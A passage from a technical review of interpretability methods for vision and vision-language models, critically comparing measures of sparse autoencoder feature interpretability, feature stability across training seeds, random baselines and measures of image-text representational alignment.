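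The size of ViT-B's lead over CLIP is less certain. When the team scored the same clicks against heatmaps from another method, ViT-B fell to 73.8 and CLIP to 72.2, cutting the lead from 6.3 points to 1.6. ViT-S fell to 69.2, below CLIP, and SigLIP was clearly last at 57.8. The way features were chosen may also favour models trained on labels, since it favours features that help tell labelled classes apart.

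Using CLIP to score descriptions of its own features could bias the results, so Colin's team repeated the scoring with six other image-text encoders. Their scores for individual descriptions correlated with CLIP's at roughly 0.7 to 0.9. SigLIP's features came last every time, even when SigLIP was used for the scoring. CLIP's features ranked third or tied for third with five of the six encoders, but fifth with BLIP, which is outside the CLIP and SigLIP families. However, all of these encoders are image-text models, so a correct description would still score badly if such models match the feature poorly to words. This is most likely to happen with unclear features.

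People were most confident about DINOv2's features, even though they located them least accurately and agreed on them least. Across the six models, confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30). When a reader finds a feature obvious from a paper's grid of top-activating images, that confidence is similarly weak evidence that they have understood the feature.

### What predicted interpretability

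Models that were more accurate at classifying ImageNet pictures, dividing scenes into regions or grouping patches into objects did not have significantly more or less interpretable features. Colin's team conclude that there is no trade-off between interpretability and capability, but six models are too few to establish that. The correlation between accuracy at dividing scenes and plausibility was −0.77 (p = 0.07), so a trade-off remains quite possible.

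The best predictor was locality, the degree to which a feature's activation is concentrated in a small part of the picture. It correlated at 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. A small area of activation gives a viewer something definite to look at, whereas the whole-image features that Ro and colleagues found in CLIP can activate on empty background. DINOv3, whose training explicitly promotes local features, scored 8.6 points higher on localizability than DINOv2.

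Models also did better if they grouped things into broad categories as people do, for example by treating a buffalo as more similar to a spider than to grass. The correlation was about 0.85 on one set of human similarity judgements, but weaker and not significant on another. Agreement with people about fine distinctions, such as those between butterfly species, did not predict how well models did.

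### A flaw in the older test

Most earlier studies used a forced-choice task. A participant sees pictures that activate a feature strongly and pictures that activate it least, then decides which of two new pictures also activates it strongly. Guessing should be right 50% of the time. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used this task in *Scale alone does not improve mechanistic interpretability in vision models* to compare nine models, testing 80 features from each.

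But a participant can choose correctly by elimination, without knowing what the feature responds to. If the least-activating pictures show corn, and so does one of the two new pictures, the other is probably right. Colin and colleagues tested this by replacing the strongly activating pictures with ones from the exact middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the feature. Participants still chose correctly in 60.0% of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

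Colin's team report that ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80% in the original study. Subtracting the baselines reverses the ranking, with ViT-B/32 about 26 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 only 23. But the reversal depends on using subtraction. As a share of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score, the results are 57.5% for ResNet-50 and 56.9% for ViT-B/32, practically a tie. The safer conclusion is that the published three-point lead is not evidence of which model is easier to interpret.

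### Similarity among activating images

Tests with people are slow, so most papers use automatic scores. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed the monosemanticity score, which is high when the pictures that activate a feature resemble one another. It needs a large collection of pictures and a separate image encoder to judge resemblance. If $a_n$ is the feature's activation on picture $n$, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between the judge's embeddings of pictures $n$ and $m$, the weighted average is

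$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}$$

If a feature is fully active on two photographs of parrots with a similarity of 0.8, its score is 0.8. If it is also half active on a photograph of a ruler, which has a similarity of 0.1 to each parrot photograph, the score drops to 0.45.

The formula printed in the paper differs in that it divides by the number of pairs, $N(N-1)$, instead of by the sum of the weights. With that formula, a feature that is fully active on ten identical pictures out of 1,000, and on nothing else, would score 0.00009. The paper reports scores of up to 1.00, which that formula could give only if every picture in the collection fully activated the feature, so the reported scores are almost certainly weighted averages.

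To check the score against human judgement, Pach's team showed people the 16 most activating pictures for each of two features and asked which set looked more similar and more focused on one thing. They collected three answers for each of 1,000 pairs, using 71 participants. The majority answer matched the score for 79.0% of pairs. Agreement was about 56%, barely above chance, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and above 90% when they differed by more than 0.8.

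This is good evidence that the score measures how similar pictures look to people, but nobody in the study had to say what the pictures had in common. A feature for the colour red might activate on roses, fire engines and stop signs, and score low despite being easy to describe. A feature that activates only on close-ups of koalas would score high, even though the pictures would not show whether it responds to the fur, the ears or the whole animal.

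The score also depends heavily on which encoder is used to measure similarity between images, so scores are comparable only when they use the same encoder. CLIP's original neurons averaged 0.01 with DINOv2 and 0.48 with a smaller version of CLIP, because the two encoders assign very different similarities to unrelated pictures.

When evaluated with DINOv2, SAEs scored much higher than the original neurons. The paper's main comparison uses the best feature in each dictionary, which reached 1.00 in the largest ones, but a feature could score 1.00 by activating on just two near-identical photographs. Average scores in CLIP's last layer were much lower, ranging from 0.12 to 0.23, with the largest dictionaries near the bottom of that range. Allowing only one active feature per picture raised the average to 0.37 in one test, but the reconstruction then accounted for only 31% of the variation in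 the embeddings.

### Predicting activation from a description

The autointerpretability score comes closer to the ordinary idea of understanding a feature, because it tests whether a written description predicts activation on new inputs. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in 2023 for neurons in language models. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted it to images in five steps:

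1. Train an SAE on the patch vectors of an image encoder.
2. Divide each picture into a 4-by-4 grid and let a captioning model, here LLaVA 1.5, describe the textures, shapes and colours in each square.
3. Find the ten pictures that activate the feature most. For five of them, give a language model every caption together with the feature's activation in that square, as a whole number from 0 to 10, and ask for a one-sentence explanation.
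4. Give a language model this explanation and the captions for ten more pictures, namely the other five strong ones and five random ones. Ask it to predict the activation in each of the 160 squares.
5. Compute the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the real values, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. Predictions can be too high throughout and still correlate well. In the paper's example, the language model explained a feature as a response to green vegetation and predicted activations of 8 or 9 for several squares where the true value was 5, yet the score was 0.76. The captions on which the explanation was based also included a square of cloudy sky with an activation of 6, the same as for a leaf. A description can evidently score well while leaving out some of what activates the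 feature.

Chiaburu's team ran the procedure on 27 configurations, combining three types of SAE, three encoders (DINOv2, SigLIP and a plain vision transformer) and three image collections. One SAE type, matching pursuit, was new to this comparison. It picks directions one at a time, choosing each to fit what the earlier ones left over. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of variation in the patch vectors that the reconstruction reproduces.

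| SAE type | Active features per patch | $R^2$ | Mean autointerpretability | Mean monosemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | about 6,100 | 0.93–0.99 | 0.15–0.35 | 0.003–0.106 |
| TopK | about 2,400 | 0.90–0.99 | 0.02–0.16 | 0.002–0.058 |
| Matching pursuit | about 100 | 0.89–0.99 | 0.28–0.43 | 0.0004–0.015 |

The researchers stress the contrast between accurate reconstruction and low interpretability, but these numbers make it look larger than it is. The patch vectors have only 384 or 768 coordinates, so an SAE with thousands of active features is not sparse in any useful sense, and it can reconstruct the vectors without separating anything. Colin's SAEs used 38 features per patch. In the table, only the matching pursuit SAEs used a remotely similar number, and they had the highest range of autointerpretability scores.

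The team also looked for correlations between seven measures of SAE quality across the 27 configurations. Only three pairs had correlations stronger than 0.6, all between measures of the dictionary's structure: how many features are active, how similar its directions are to one another, and how far those directions are from real patch vectors. Monosemanticity and autointerpretability did not correlate with each other, and neither correlated strongly with any other measure.

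Part of that disagreement may come from how Chiaburu's team computed monosemanticity. They used the printed formula, which lowers the score of any feature that is rarely active. This would explain why their sparsest SAEs have the lowest monosemanticity. It may also be why the original neurons of DINOv2 scored higher than SAE features on bird photographs (0.060 against 0.050), the opposite of what Pach and colleagues found for CLIP. For the same model and photographs, the SAE had the higher autointerpretability score (0.35 against 0.28). The judge also differed between encoders. The two scores may still be unrelated, but showing that would require a rerun with the weighted average and a single judge.

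Evidence that autointerpretability matches human understanding is limited for images. Chiaburu and colleagues surveyed 21 people, of whom 16 gave usable answers, about two features, one that responds to branches and one that responds to water. Participants saw the pictures themselves and predicted activation on a three-point scale. Over the 14 pictures that allowed a comparison, their scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. Both features are easy to name, so the survey provides little evidence about unclear ones.

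Turning pictures into captions also loses information. A feature might respond to a particular curve or arrangement of feathers that the caption reduces to "intricate patterns". The captions do carry some of the relevant content, since shuffling them reduced one SAE's average score from 0.35 to about −0.01. But that SAE's average score ranged from 0.20 to 0.35 depending on which language model did the explaining and predicting. A low score could therefore result from the feature, the captions or the language model, and Chiaburu's team acknowledge that they cannot fully separate these.

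### Comparing features with annotated concepts

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, avoid generated descriptions by starting from things that people have already marked in pictures. They used the CUB bird photographs, which have labels such as "striped belly", and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. For each concept they looked for the feature whose activation best coincides with it, counting a feature as simply on or off. The measure is

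$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where $P$ is the share of the feature's pictures that show the concept and $R$ is the share of the concept's pictures that activate the feature. If 100 birds have striped bellies and a feature is active on 80 pictures, 60 of which show such birds, then $P$ is 0.75, $R$ is 0.6 and $F_1$ is 0.67.

An SAE may split one concept across several features, so the method can combine up to three. It takes the best match, sets aside the pictures that feature covers, and searches for the feature that best matches the rest. A group counts as active when any of its features is active. Groups matched the annotations better than single features did, but for birds they still did much worse than a linear classifier trained separately for each attribute on the same CLIP embeddings. The embeddings contain information about these attributes that the SAEs do not isolate, even in groups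 of three features.

A match can also be accidental, since a feature that coincides with webbed feet might respond to water instead. To test this, Klotz's team used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a bird's plain breast changed to a spotted one, or a street scene with the car removed. If the matches are right, the features matched to "spotted" should switch on after the first edit, and those matched to "plain" should switch off. The score is the average change for the added attribute minus the average change for the removed one. For example, if the "spotted" group switches on in 40% of pairs and the "plain" group switches off in 30%, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score is $0.4 - (-0.3) = 0.7$.

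Larger dictionaries often did better on the matching test than on the editing test. For TopK SAEs on birds, matching improved up to 2,048 features, while the response to edits peaked at a small dictionary size and then fell sharply. On everyday scenes, the response to edits declined in the larger dictionaries for three of the four SAE types. Klotz's team therefore recommend dictionaries of moderate size. Pach's team judged each dictionary by its best monosemanticity score, which would have favoured the largest. Klotz's team also found that monosemanticity differed little between trained SAEs, untrained SAEs and random activations, whereas matching and editing separated them clearly.

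This approach depends on the annotations, as the researchers acknowledge, and it averages over concepts, not features. Three features for each of CUB's 312 attributes would account for at most 936 features in a dictionary of 4,096. The score can therefore be high even if thousands of features match no labelled concept.

### Which claims the measures support

Papers use "interpretable features" for all of these results, but the claims they can support are quite different.

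| Measure | What a high score supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Localizability | People can predict where the feature activates in a new picture | Whether they can say what it responds to |
| Plausibility and agreement | People give similar descriptions that fit the strongest examples | Whether the descriptions hold for weaker activations |
| Monosemanticity | The activating pictures resemble one another, according to one encoder | What they have in common |
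| Autointerpretability | A description predicts activation on new pictures, as far as captions convey them | Whether the description is complete |
| Concept matching | A few features coincide with a labelled concept | Whether they respond to the concept or to something that accompanies it |
| Edited pairs | The matched features respond when the concept itself changes | What the many unmatched features respond to |

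For CLIP, the evidence from Colin's team suggests that when a feature matters for recognising objects, people usually do much better than chance at pointing to where it activates, and their descriptions typically fit its strongest examples better than descriptions of other features would. The evidence here doesn't give a percentage of features that people can describe, which would require an agreed pass mark and a sample of the whole dictionary.

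## Are the features in the model, or made by the method?

A feature that people can describe may still be a product of the SAE that extracted it. The model determines the activations, but there may be several ways to divide them into features, and an SAE returns only one. A dictionary of features is identifiable if no other dictionary reconstructs the activations equally well with equally few active features. If the dictionary isn't identifiable, a good fit doesn't show that the SAE found the features the model uses.

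### Why a good fit is not enough

Suppose the activations are points that lie evenly around a circle, and a dictionary contains four directions: east, north, west and south. Every point is a weighted sum of at most two neighbouring directions. Turning all four directions by 45 degrees gives a new dictionary that also reconstructs every point exactly from at most two directions, with the same average sparsity penalty. Yet no direction in one dictionary has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with any direction in the other. Which dictionary an SAE learns depends on its random starting weights, which researchers can vary by changing a number called the seed.

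Sparsity can settle the choice between the two dictionaries when the activations lie mostly along particular directions. If every point lay exactly east, north, west or south, the first dictionary would need one active feature per point and the second would need two, so training would favour the first. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) summarises the classical theory of when training can recover a true dictionary. The proofs typically assume that features are active independently and that their directions overlap little. Photographs often violate the first assumption. For example, pictures of surfboards usually contain water too.

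Researchers can test recovery directly on synthetic activations because they choose the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) combined 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were far more common than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, but TopK recovered only 43% of the true features and the other three types 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200.

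### Training the same SAE five times

Nobody can make this check on a real VLM, because its true features are unknown, but researchers can retrain the SAE and see whether the same features return. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) did this for SigLIP2, the successor to SigLIP, in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*. They trained five BatchTopK SAEs, each with 4,096 features, on the same embeddings of everyday photographs and captions, changing only the random seed.

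The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so the researchers pair the features of two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity. Stability is the average cosine similarity of the pairs:

$$\text{Stability}(D, D') = \max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} \cos\big(d_i,\, d'_{\pi(i)}\big)$$

$c$ is the number of features, $d_i$ is a direction in the first dictionary, and $d'_{\pi(i)}$ is the direction paired with it in the second. Two identical dictionaries score 1, while the SigLIP2 dictionaries averaged 0.16.

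But the 512 features with the highest average activation account for about 99% of total activation, and their stability is 0.92. Since these 512 contribute 0.115 to the overall average stability, the other 3,584 can average at most about 0.05, which is no better than random directions.

Papadimitriou and colleagues also varied the training data, from five images per caption to five captions per image. Most features are active only for images or only for captions, and the mix changed how many of each kind the SAE found. The most active features stayed much the same, although the evidence is a visual comparison of maps, not a stability score.

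### Are the rare features noise?

Papadimitriou and colleagues found that many of the rarely used features are coherent, such as one for yaks and one for Valentine's Day hearts. The most used features cover broader things like "red" and "two women".

Average activation does not distinguish rare features from unimportant ones. A yak feature may matter most to somebody sorting wildlife photographs, but if it is as strong as the feature for red when active, and active on a thousandth as many pictures, its average is a thousandth as high. Reconstruction error has the same bias, because missing yaks barely increases an SAE's error on a collection with few yaks in it.

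The rare features in the synthetic experiment were real, because the researchers had put them there, but most of the SAEs missed nearly all of them. So a rare feature's failure to reappear in another SAE is weak evidence that the model lacks it. By the same reasoning, any one SAE's yak feature may differ in direction from the model's own yak feature, if the model has one.

In language models, unstable features look less valuable. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on a middle layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as returning if another SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of features were stable, meaning that they returned in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, returning in at most 5%. Automatic explanations of the unstable features often concerned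 fragments of words, and 39% contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable features. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to compensate for their rarity, still harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less.

Word fragments have no obvious counterpart in whole-image embeddings, so SigLIP2's rare features may not be as superficial. The two studies' stability figures are not comparable, because one is an average similarity and the other is how often similarities pass a threshold. The GPT-2 SAEs were trained on a billion activations, while the SigLIP2 dataset had 600,000 embeddings. More training reduced the share of unstable features in GPT-2 until it levelled off at about 8%. Longer training might also make more of SigLIP2's features stable, though perhaps not all of them.

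### Random baselines

With a random baseline, researchers check how well an SAE scores when part of it cannot learn. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and compared them with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the feature directions keep their random starting values, and the SAE learns only when to activate them.
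- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random start.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine what activates each feature stay random, and the SAE learns the activation thresholds and the directions.

The table gives results for a BatchTopK SAE on a middle layer of Gemma, with 73,728 features, about 160 of them active at a time. Probing accuracy is how often a classifier correctly predicts a property, such as the language of a text, from the single best feature. Guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing the features can make the model place Paris in Japan without altering other facts about Paris.

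| Version | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Autointerpretability here means how accurately a feature's description predicts whether a text activates the feature. The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained version scored 0.90.

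The researchers overstate their results when they conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs. Their headline figures compare the trained SAE with whichever baseline does best on each measure, and no single baseline does well on all of them. Across their models and layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

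The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any direction it needs to learn, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Raising the minimum similarity to the random start from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces that 0.6 to 0.31. Causal editing then scored 0.68 and probing 0.64. These scores are still close to the trained SAE's, and they support the paper's point better than the results at 0.8 do.

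Some of the ties in causal editing have a simpler explanation. The measure averages whether the target fact changes and whether the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. In the Llama experiments, one baseline had an explained variance of 0 and chance-level probing results, but it still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. A near tie this close to 0.5 is poor evidence that the two are equally good.

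The probing result is harder to dismiss, because the frozen decoder's directions are entirely random, yet it scores within 0.03 of the trained SAE. With tens of thousands of features, some will track a common property by chance, so a good probing score does not show that an SAE has found the model's own directions. The work is convincing as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, which is how Korznikov and colleagues present it.

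The evidence from random baselines applies only partly to VLMs. A comparison by eye of trained and random SAEs on CLIP's image encoder used rarely active features from four layers. Some trained features were clearer than random ones in two of the layers, but many were ambiguous in the other two. In tests by Klotz's team, monosemanticity hardly separated trained from untrained SAEs, so for images, random baselines weaken the evidence from monosemanticity more than the evidence from concept matching and edited pairs.

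### How reliable the benchmarks are

A tie can also mean that the measure is too noisy to detect a difference. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used Gemma-2-2B and synthetic data to audit SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs on language models. Two of the tests remove selected features and check whether a classifier loses the intended information and nothing else. At one common setting, scores on both tests fell as the SAEs trained. On one of the two, a perfect SAE built from the synthetic data's true features scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

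Probing was more reliable. Its most reliable version uses 113 datasets, and repeated evaluations of the same SAE varied by only about 0.2%. The ordinary single-feature version is noisier, and Chanin estimates that two single runs must differ by about 0.035 before the difference is reliable. The gap between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder was 0.029. Korznikov's team averaged over three seeds, which reduces the noise, but a gap of that size is still hard to interpret.

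Small improvements to SAEs are even harder to detect. Chanin trained four similar variants of one design with three seeds each, and the variants could be distinguished with any confidence on only 7 of 34 measures. On several of the others, the best variant was different for each seed. The audit did not include image features, but a paper that compares VLM dictionaries on one seed also risks mistaking variation between seeds for a real difference.

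### Subspaces that return when features do not

The information in an unstable feature could be missing from another SAE, or the other SAE could divide it differently among its features. In the compass example, the rotated dictionary has no "east" feature, but both dictionaries span the same plane.

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for shared regions of this kind in GPT-2. They took the unstable directions from one SAE and found the main dimensions along which these vary. Those dimensions captured the unstable directions of a second SAE about as well as the second SAE's own main dimensions did. The individual directions change from seed to seed but stay within largely the same subspace.

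The team then reproduced the effect with synthetic data in 32 dimensions. Eighty features each had their own direction, and another 20 shared a single plane. The 80 appeared in nearly every SAE, but the 20 appeared only about a quarter of the time. The mechanism doesn't depend on text, so it could well operate in a VLM that stores hue, for example, in a plane.

A larger reproducible subspace reveals less about the features in it. GPT-2's unstable features occupy an effective 59 to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. Unlike a plane, a subspace that large hardly narrows down what any one feature represents. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge that shared subspaces may not explain every unstable feature.

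### Does removing a feature have the same effect?

Two features can have similar directions and still do different things, because they may be active on different parts of a picture. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compares their effects. The study uses two vision encoders, DINOv2 and the image half of SigLIP. In each setting, Li trained five SAEs and paired their features one to one by direction. The test ablates a feature, separately ablates its partner in another SAE, and compares the two changes in the encoder's final output, $\delta$ and $\delta'$:

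$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

The sums run over a set of images, and a pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. A pair barely passes if the partner changes the output in the same way but only half as much.

| Encoder and layer | Features in the SAE | Active per patch | Pairs that pass | Features that pass in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
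| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% | 58% |

None of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed when the second SAE had random directions, and no pair passed when Li shuffled the partners. This test therefore distinguishes learned features from random ones far more clearly than the SAEBench measures did.

The 12% may reflect the SAEs as much as DINOv2. The SAEs are hardly sparse, with 552 active features for a vector of 768 numbers. Dictionary size matters too. At layer 11 of DINOv2, about 41% of pairs passed with 6,144 features and 70% with half as many, which fits Klotz's advice to use dictionaries of moderate size.

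Similar directions did not guarantee similar effects. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with closely matching weights failed. Li shows why by computing the same error at the layer where the ablation happens, where it equals

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of their activations across patches, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. Even if the directions and strengths are identical, so that $c = r = 1$, the error stays within 0.25 only if $\rho$ is at least 0.875.

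A feature's name may carry over more easily than its effect. Few features in the study clearly matched a labelled object, but when both features in a pair did, they usually matched the same one. Even among the 30 such pairs that failed the ablation test, 29 matched the same object.

Li's results also limit how far a shared subspace can explain features that are missing from a second SAE. If the second SAE mixes the same content differently, a combination of its features should be able to replace the missing one. Li fitted a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features, but for SigLIP this raised the number of passing pairs only from 1,057 to 1,104 out of 2,560. Among poorly matched features, at most 11 pairs passed in any setting.

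The compass dictionaries show that dictionaries can share a subspace without reproducing the same ablation. They cover the same plane perfectly, but even the best weighted sum of the second dictionary's contributions reproduces the contribution of "east" with an error of about 0.43, because the rotated features switch on and off at different points of the circle.

### How much the stable features rescue

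Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that SAEs are reliable tools for studying VLM embeddings as long as users concentrate on the most active features. This is the best-supported defence of the method, and Gerasimov and colleagues strengthen it with a control. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, even though automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. Whether features recur therefore depends on something the model has learned.

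However, these comparisons mostly change the seed and keep the SAE design and the loss the same. A quirk of the method that affects every run would look like a stable feature of the model. On the same layer of GPT-2, the share of stable features ranged from 50% to 81% depending on the type of SAE and its sparsity, so stability depends partly on the method.

Researchers can also design a dictionary to have stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAEs, kept those most likely to reappear, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained nearly as much variation as an ordinary SAE, so a good fit does not require unstable features. But this selection favours features that are already easy to recover, so it may discard the feature that somebody studying yaks needs.

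Other methods add constraints that push different runs towards the same answer. Archetypal SAEs, for example, tie each direction to typical examples derived from the data. Li reports that Brzozowski and Chung traced the stability of these SAEs to their starting weights and to how researchers measured stability. A constraint can also produce agreement without showing that the features are in the model. In the compass example, a rule that one direction must point east would give every run the same dictionary, even without evidence that east has a special role in the model. A constraint is informative if there is independent evidence for it, or if the resulting features predict something it did not guarantee, such as the effect of an ablation.

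For SigLIP2, this defence holds for a few hundred common features, which researchers can find again when they train the SAE with a different seed, although nobody has shown that the effects of ablating them carry over between runs. It is much weaker for rare features, because SAEs trained with different seeds often share at most a subspace or a name for them. An unclear feature from a single SAE could come from the model or from that one training run, and studying the images that activate it more closely will not show which.

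## What does it mean for image and text representations to be aligned?

To compare whole representations, researchers compute a vector for each image and each caption in a set of captioned images, then measure how well the two sets of vectors correspond. This doesn't require an SAE, so the results don't depend on one SAE's dictionary. But there are several measures of this representational alignment, and two models can look well aligned on one and badly aligned on another.

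### Four ways to measure alignment

For a contrastive model, the most direct measure of alignment is the cosine similarity between an image and its own caption, averaged over all pairs. This average means little unless it is compared with the similarities of mismatched pairs, because a model can pick the right caption at a similarity of 0.30 if every other caption scores lower, and miss it at 0.90 if a wrong caption scores 0.91. In CLIP, even true pairs have low similarities because of the modality gap. Retrieval accuracy includes the comparison because it is the share of images whose own caption is the closest one.

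Neither number works for two models trained separately, because their vectors have no common space and often differ in length. One remedy is to fit a linear map, a matrix $W$ that turns each image vector $x_i$ into an approximation of its caption's vector $y_i$ by minimising

$$\sum_i \lVert W x_i - y_i \rVert^2$$

Only the error on new image-caption pairs is informative. If the image vectors have 1,024 numbers and there are 1,000 training pairs, some matrix can usually map every training image's vector exactly to its caption's vector, even if the captions have been randomly shuffled.

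Neighbour overlap needs no map. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used it to compare vision models with language models. For each of $n$ items, they find the $k$ nearest images and, separately, the $k$ nearest captions, and count how many items appear in both sets:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^{\text{image}}(i) \cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

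If an item's two nearest images are {dog, fox} and its two nearest texts are {dog, pet}, its overlap is 1/2. Two unrelated models would share $k/(n-1)$ of their neighbours by chance, which is 1% for $n = 1{,}001$ items and $k = 10$ neighbours.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) takes every pair of items into account, near or far. It starts from a table $K$ of dot products between all the images and a table $L$ of dot products between all the captions. Centring shifts each table so that every row and column averages zero. CKA is then the cosine similarity of the two centred tables, treated as long vectors:

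$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} \bar K_{ij}\,\bar L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} \bar K_{ij}^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_{ij} \bar L_{ij}^2}}$$

It runs from 0 to 1, and rotating either space leaves it unchanged.

A small example shows how far these measures can diverge. Suppose an image model and a text model each place eight items on a line. The image model places dogs close together if their poses are similar, while the text model does so if their breeds are similar. The two models' arrangements of cars differ in the same way.

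| | Dog A | Dog B | Dog C | Dog D | Car A | Car B | Car C | Car D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image position | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 100 | 101 | 103 | 104 |
| Text position | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 100 | 103 | 101 | 104 |

For points on a line, CKA is the squared correlation between the two sets of positions, which is 0.999 here. Yet no item has the same nearest neighbour in both rows, so the overlap at $k = 1$ is 0. CKA is high because the distance between dogs and cars is much larger than the other distances.

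Nearest-neighbour overlap can also be high when CKA is low. For example, a dataset might contain two dogs, two cars, two boats and two chairs, with the members of each pair 0.2 apart in both spaces. If the pairs are centred at −3, −1, 1 and 3 in the image space and at −1, 3, −3 and 1 in the text space, every item keeps its nearest neighbour, so the overlap is 1. CKA is almost 0 because the pairs' positions in the two spaces are uncorrelated.

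### Evidence that separate models correspond

Merullo and colleagues showed in 2023 that a single learned matrix can connect a frozen vision model to a frozen language model well enough to caption pictures and answer questions about them. This is good evidence that a simple map can make the vision model's information usable by the language model. It is weaker evidence that the two models organise that information alike, because a matrix can stretch some directions and erase others. The matrix's outputs also only have to lead the language model to the right words, and need not resemble its own representation of the caption.

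In *Hyperdimensional Cross-Modal Alignment of Frozen Language and Image Models*, Dalvi and Honavar (2026) generate captions without training a matrix by gradient descent. Their method turns each vector into 50,000 plus and minus signs, multiplies the signs for the image by those for the caption so far, and stores the results under the word that comes next. They see this as building on an existing compatibility between the models. But the multiplied signs resemble neither input, and the method learns from captioned images which combinations go with which word, so it could probably work even if the image and text spaces had no geometry in common.

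Huh's team compared the geometry directly, using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They paired vision models with language models from three families, BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA. For each pair, they computed the overlap of the ten nearest neighbours for every combination of layers and reported the highest. Language models that predicted text better generally had more overlap with vision models, up to 0.16. CLIP's image encoders had the most overlap, as expected from models trained with captions, but their overlap fell after further training to classify ImageNet pictures.

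Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that networks trained on different data, and even on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The mathematical argument for it concerns an idealised contrastive learner that judges whether two observations occurred close together. After enough training, the dot product of two representations equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

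$$\log \frac{P(a, b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

If umbrellas and rain each appear in 5% of scenes and appear together in 2%, they appear together 8 times as often as they would if they were independent. The natural logarithm of that ratio is about 2.1. If every event corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one text, these probabilities are the same for images and text, so an image learner and a text learner both learn the value 2.1.

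Real images and texts don't correspond one to one. Captions leave out most of what a photograph shows, and Huh and colleagues give "I believe in the freedom of speech" as an example of a sentence that no image conveys. They therefore expect alignment to be limited by how much information images and texts share. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions increased alignment.

### Is an overlap of 0.16 large?

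An overlap of 0.16 means an average of 1.6 of an item's ten neighbours are the same in both models, about 16 times the chance level. Huh's team left open whether the remaining 0.84 is noise or a real difference between the models.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, tested newer models on the same Wikipedia data and found a maximum image-text alignment score of 0.143, between DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B. For comparison, two vision models reached 0.538 with each other. Wikipedia's captions partly explain the low image-text score, because they are short and often say little about the picture. On two collections with captions written to describe the images, the best separately trained image-text pairs scored above 0.3, still well below the roughly 0.5 of same-modality pairs.

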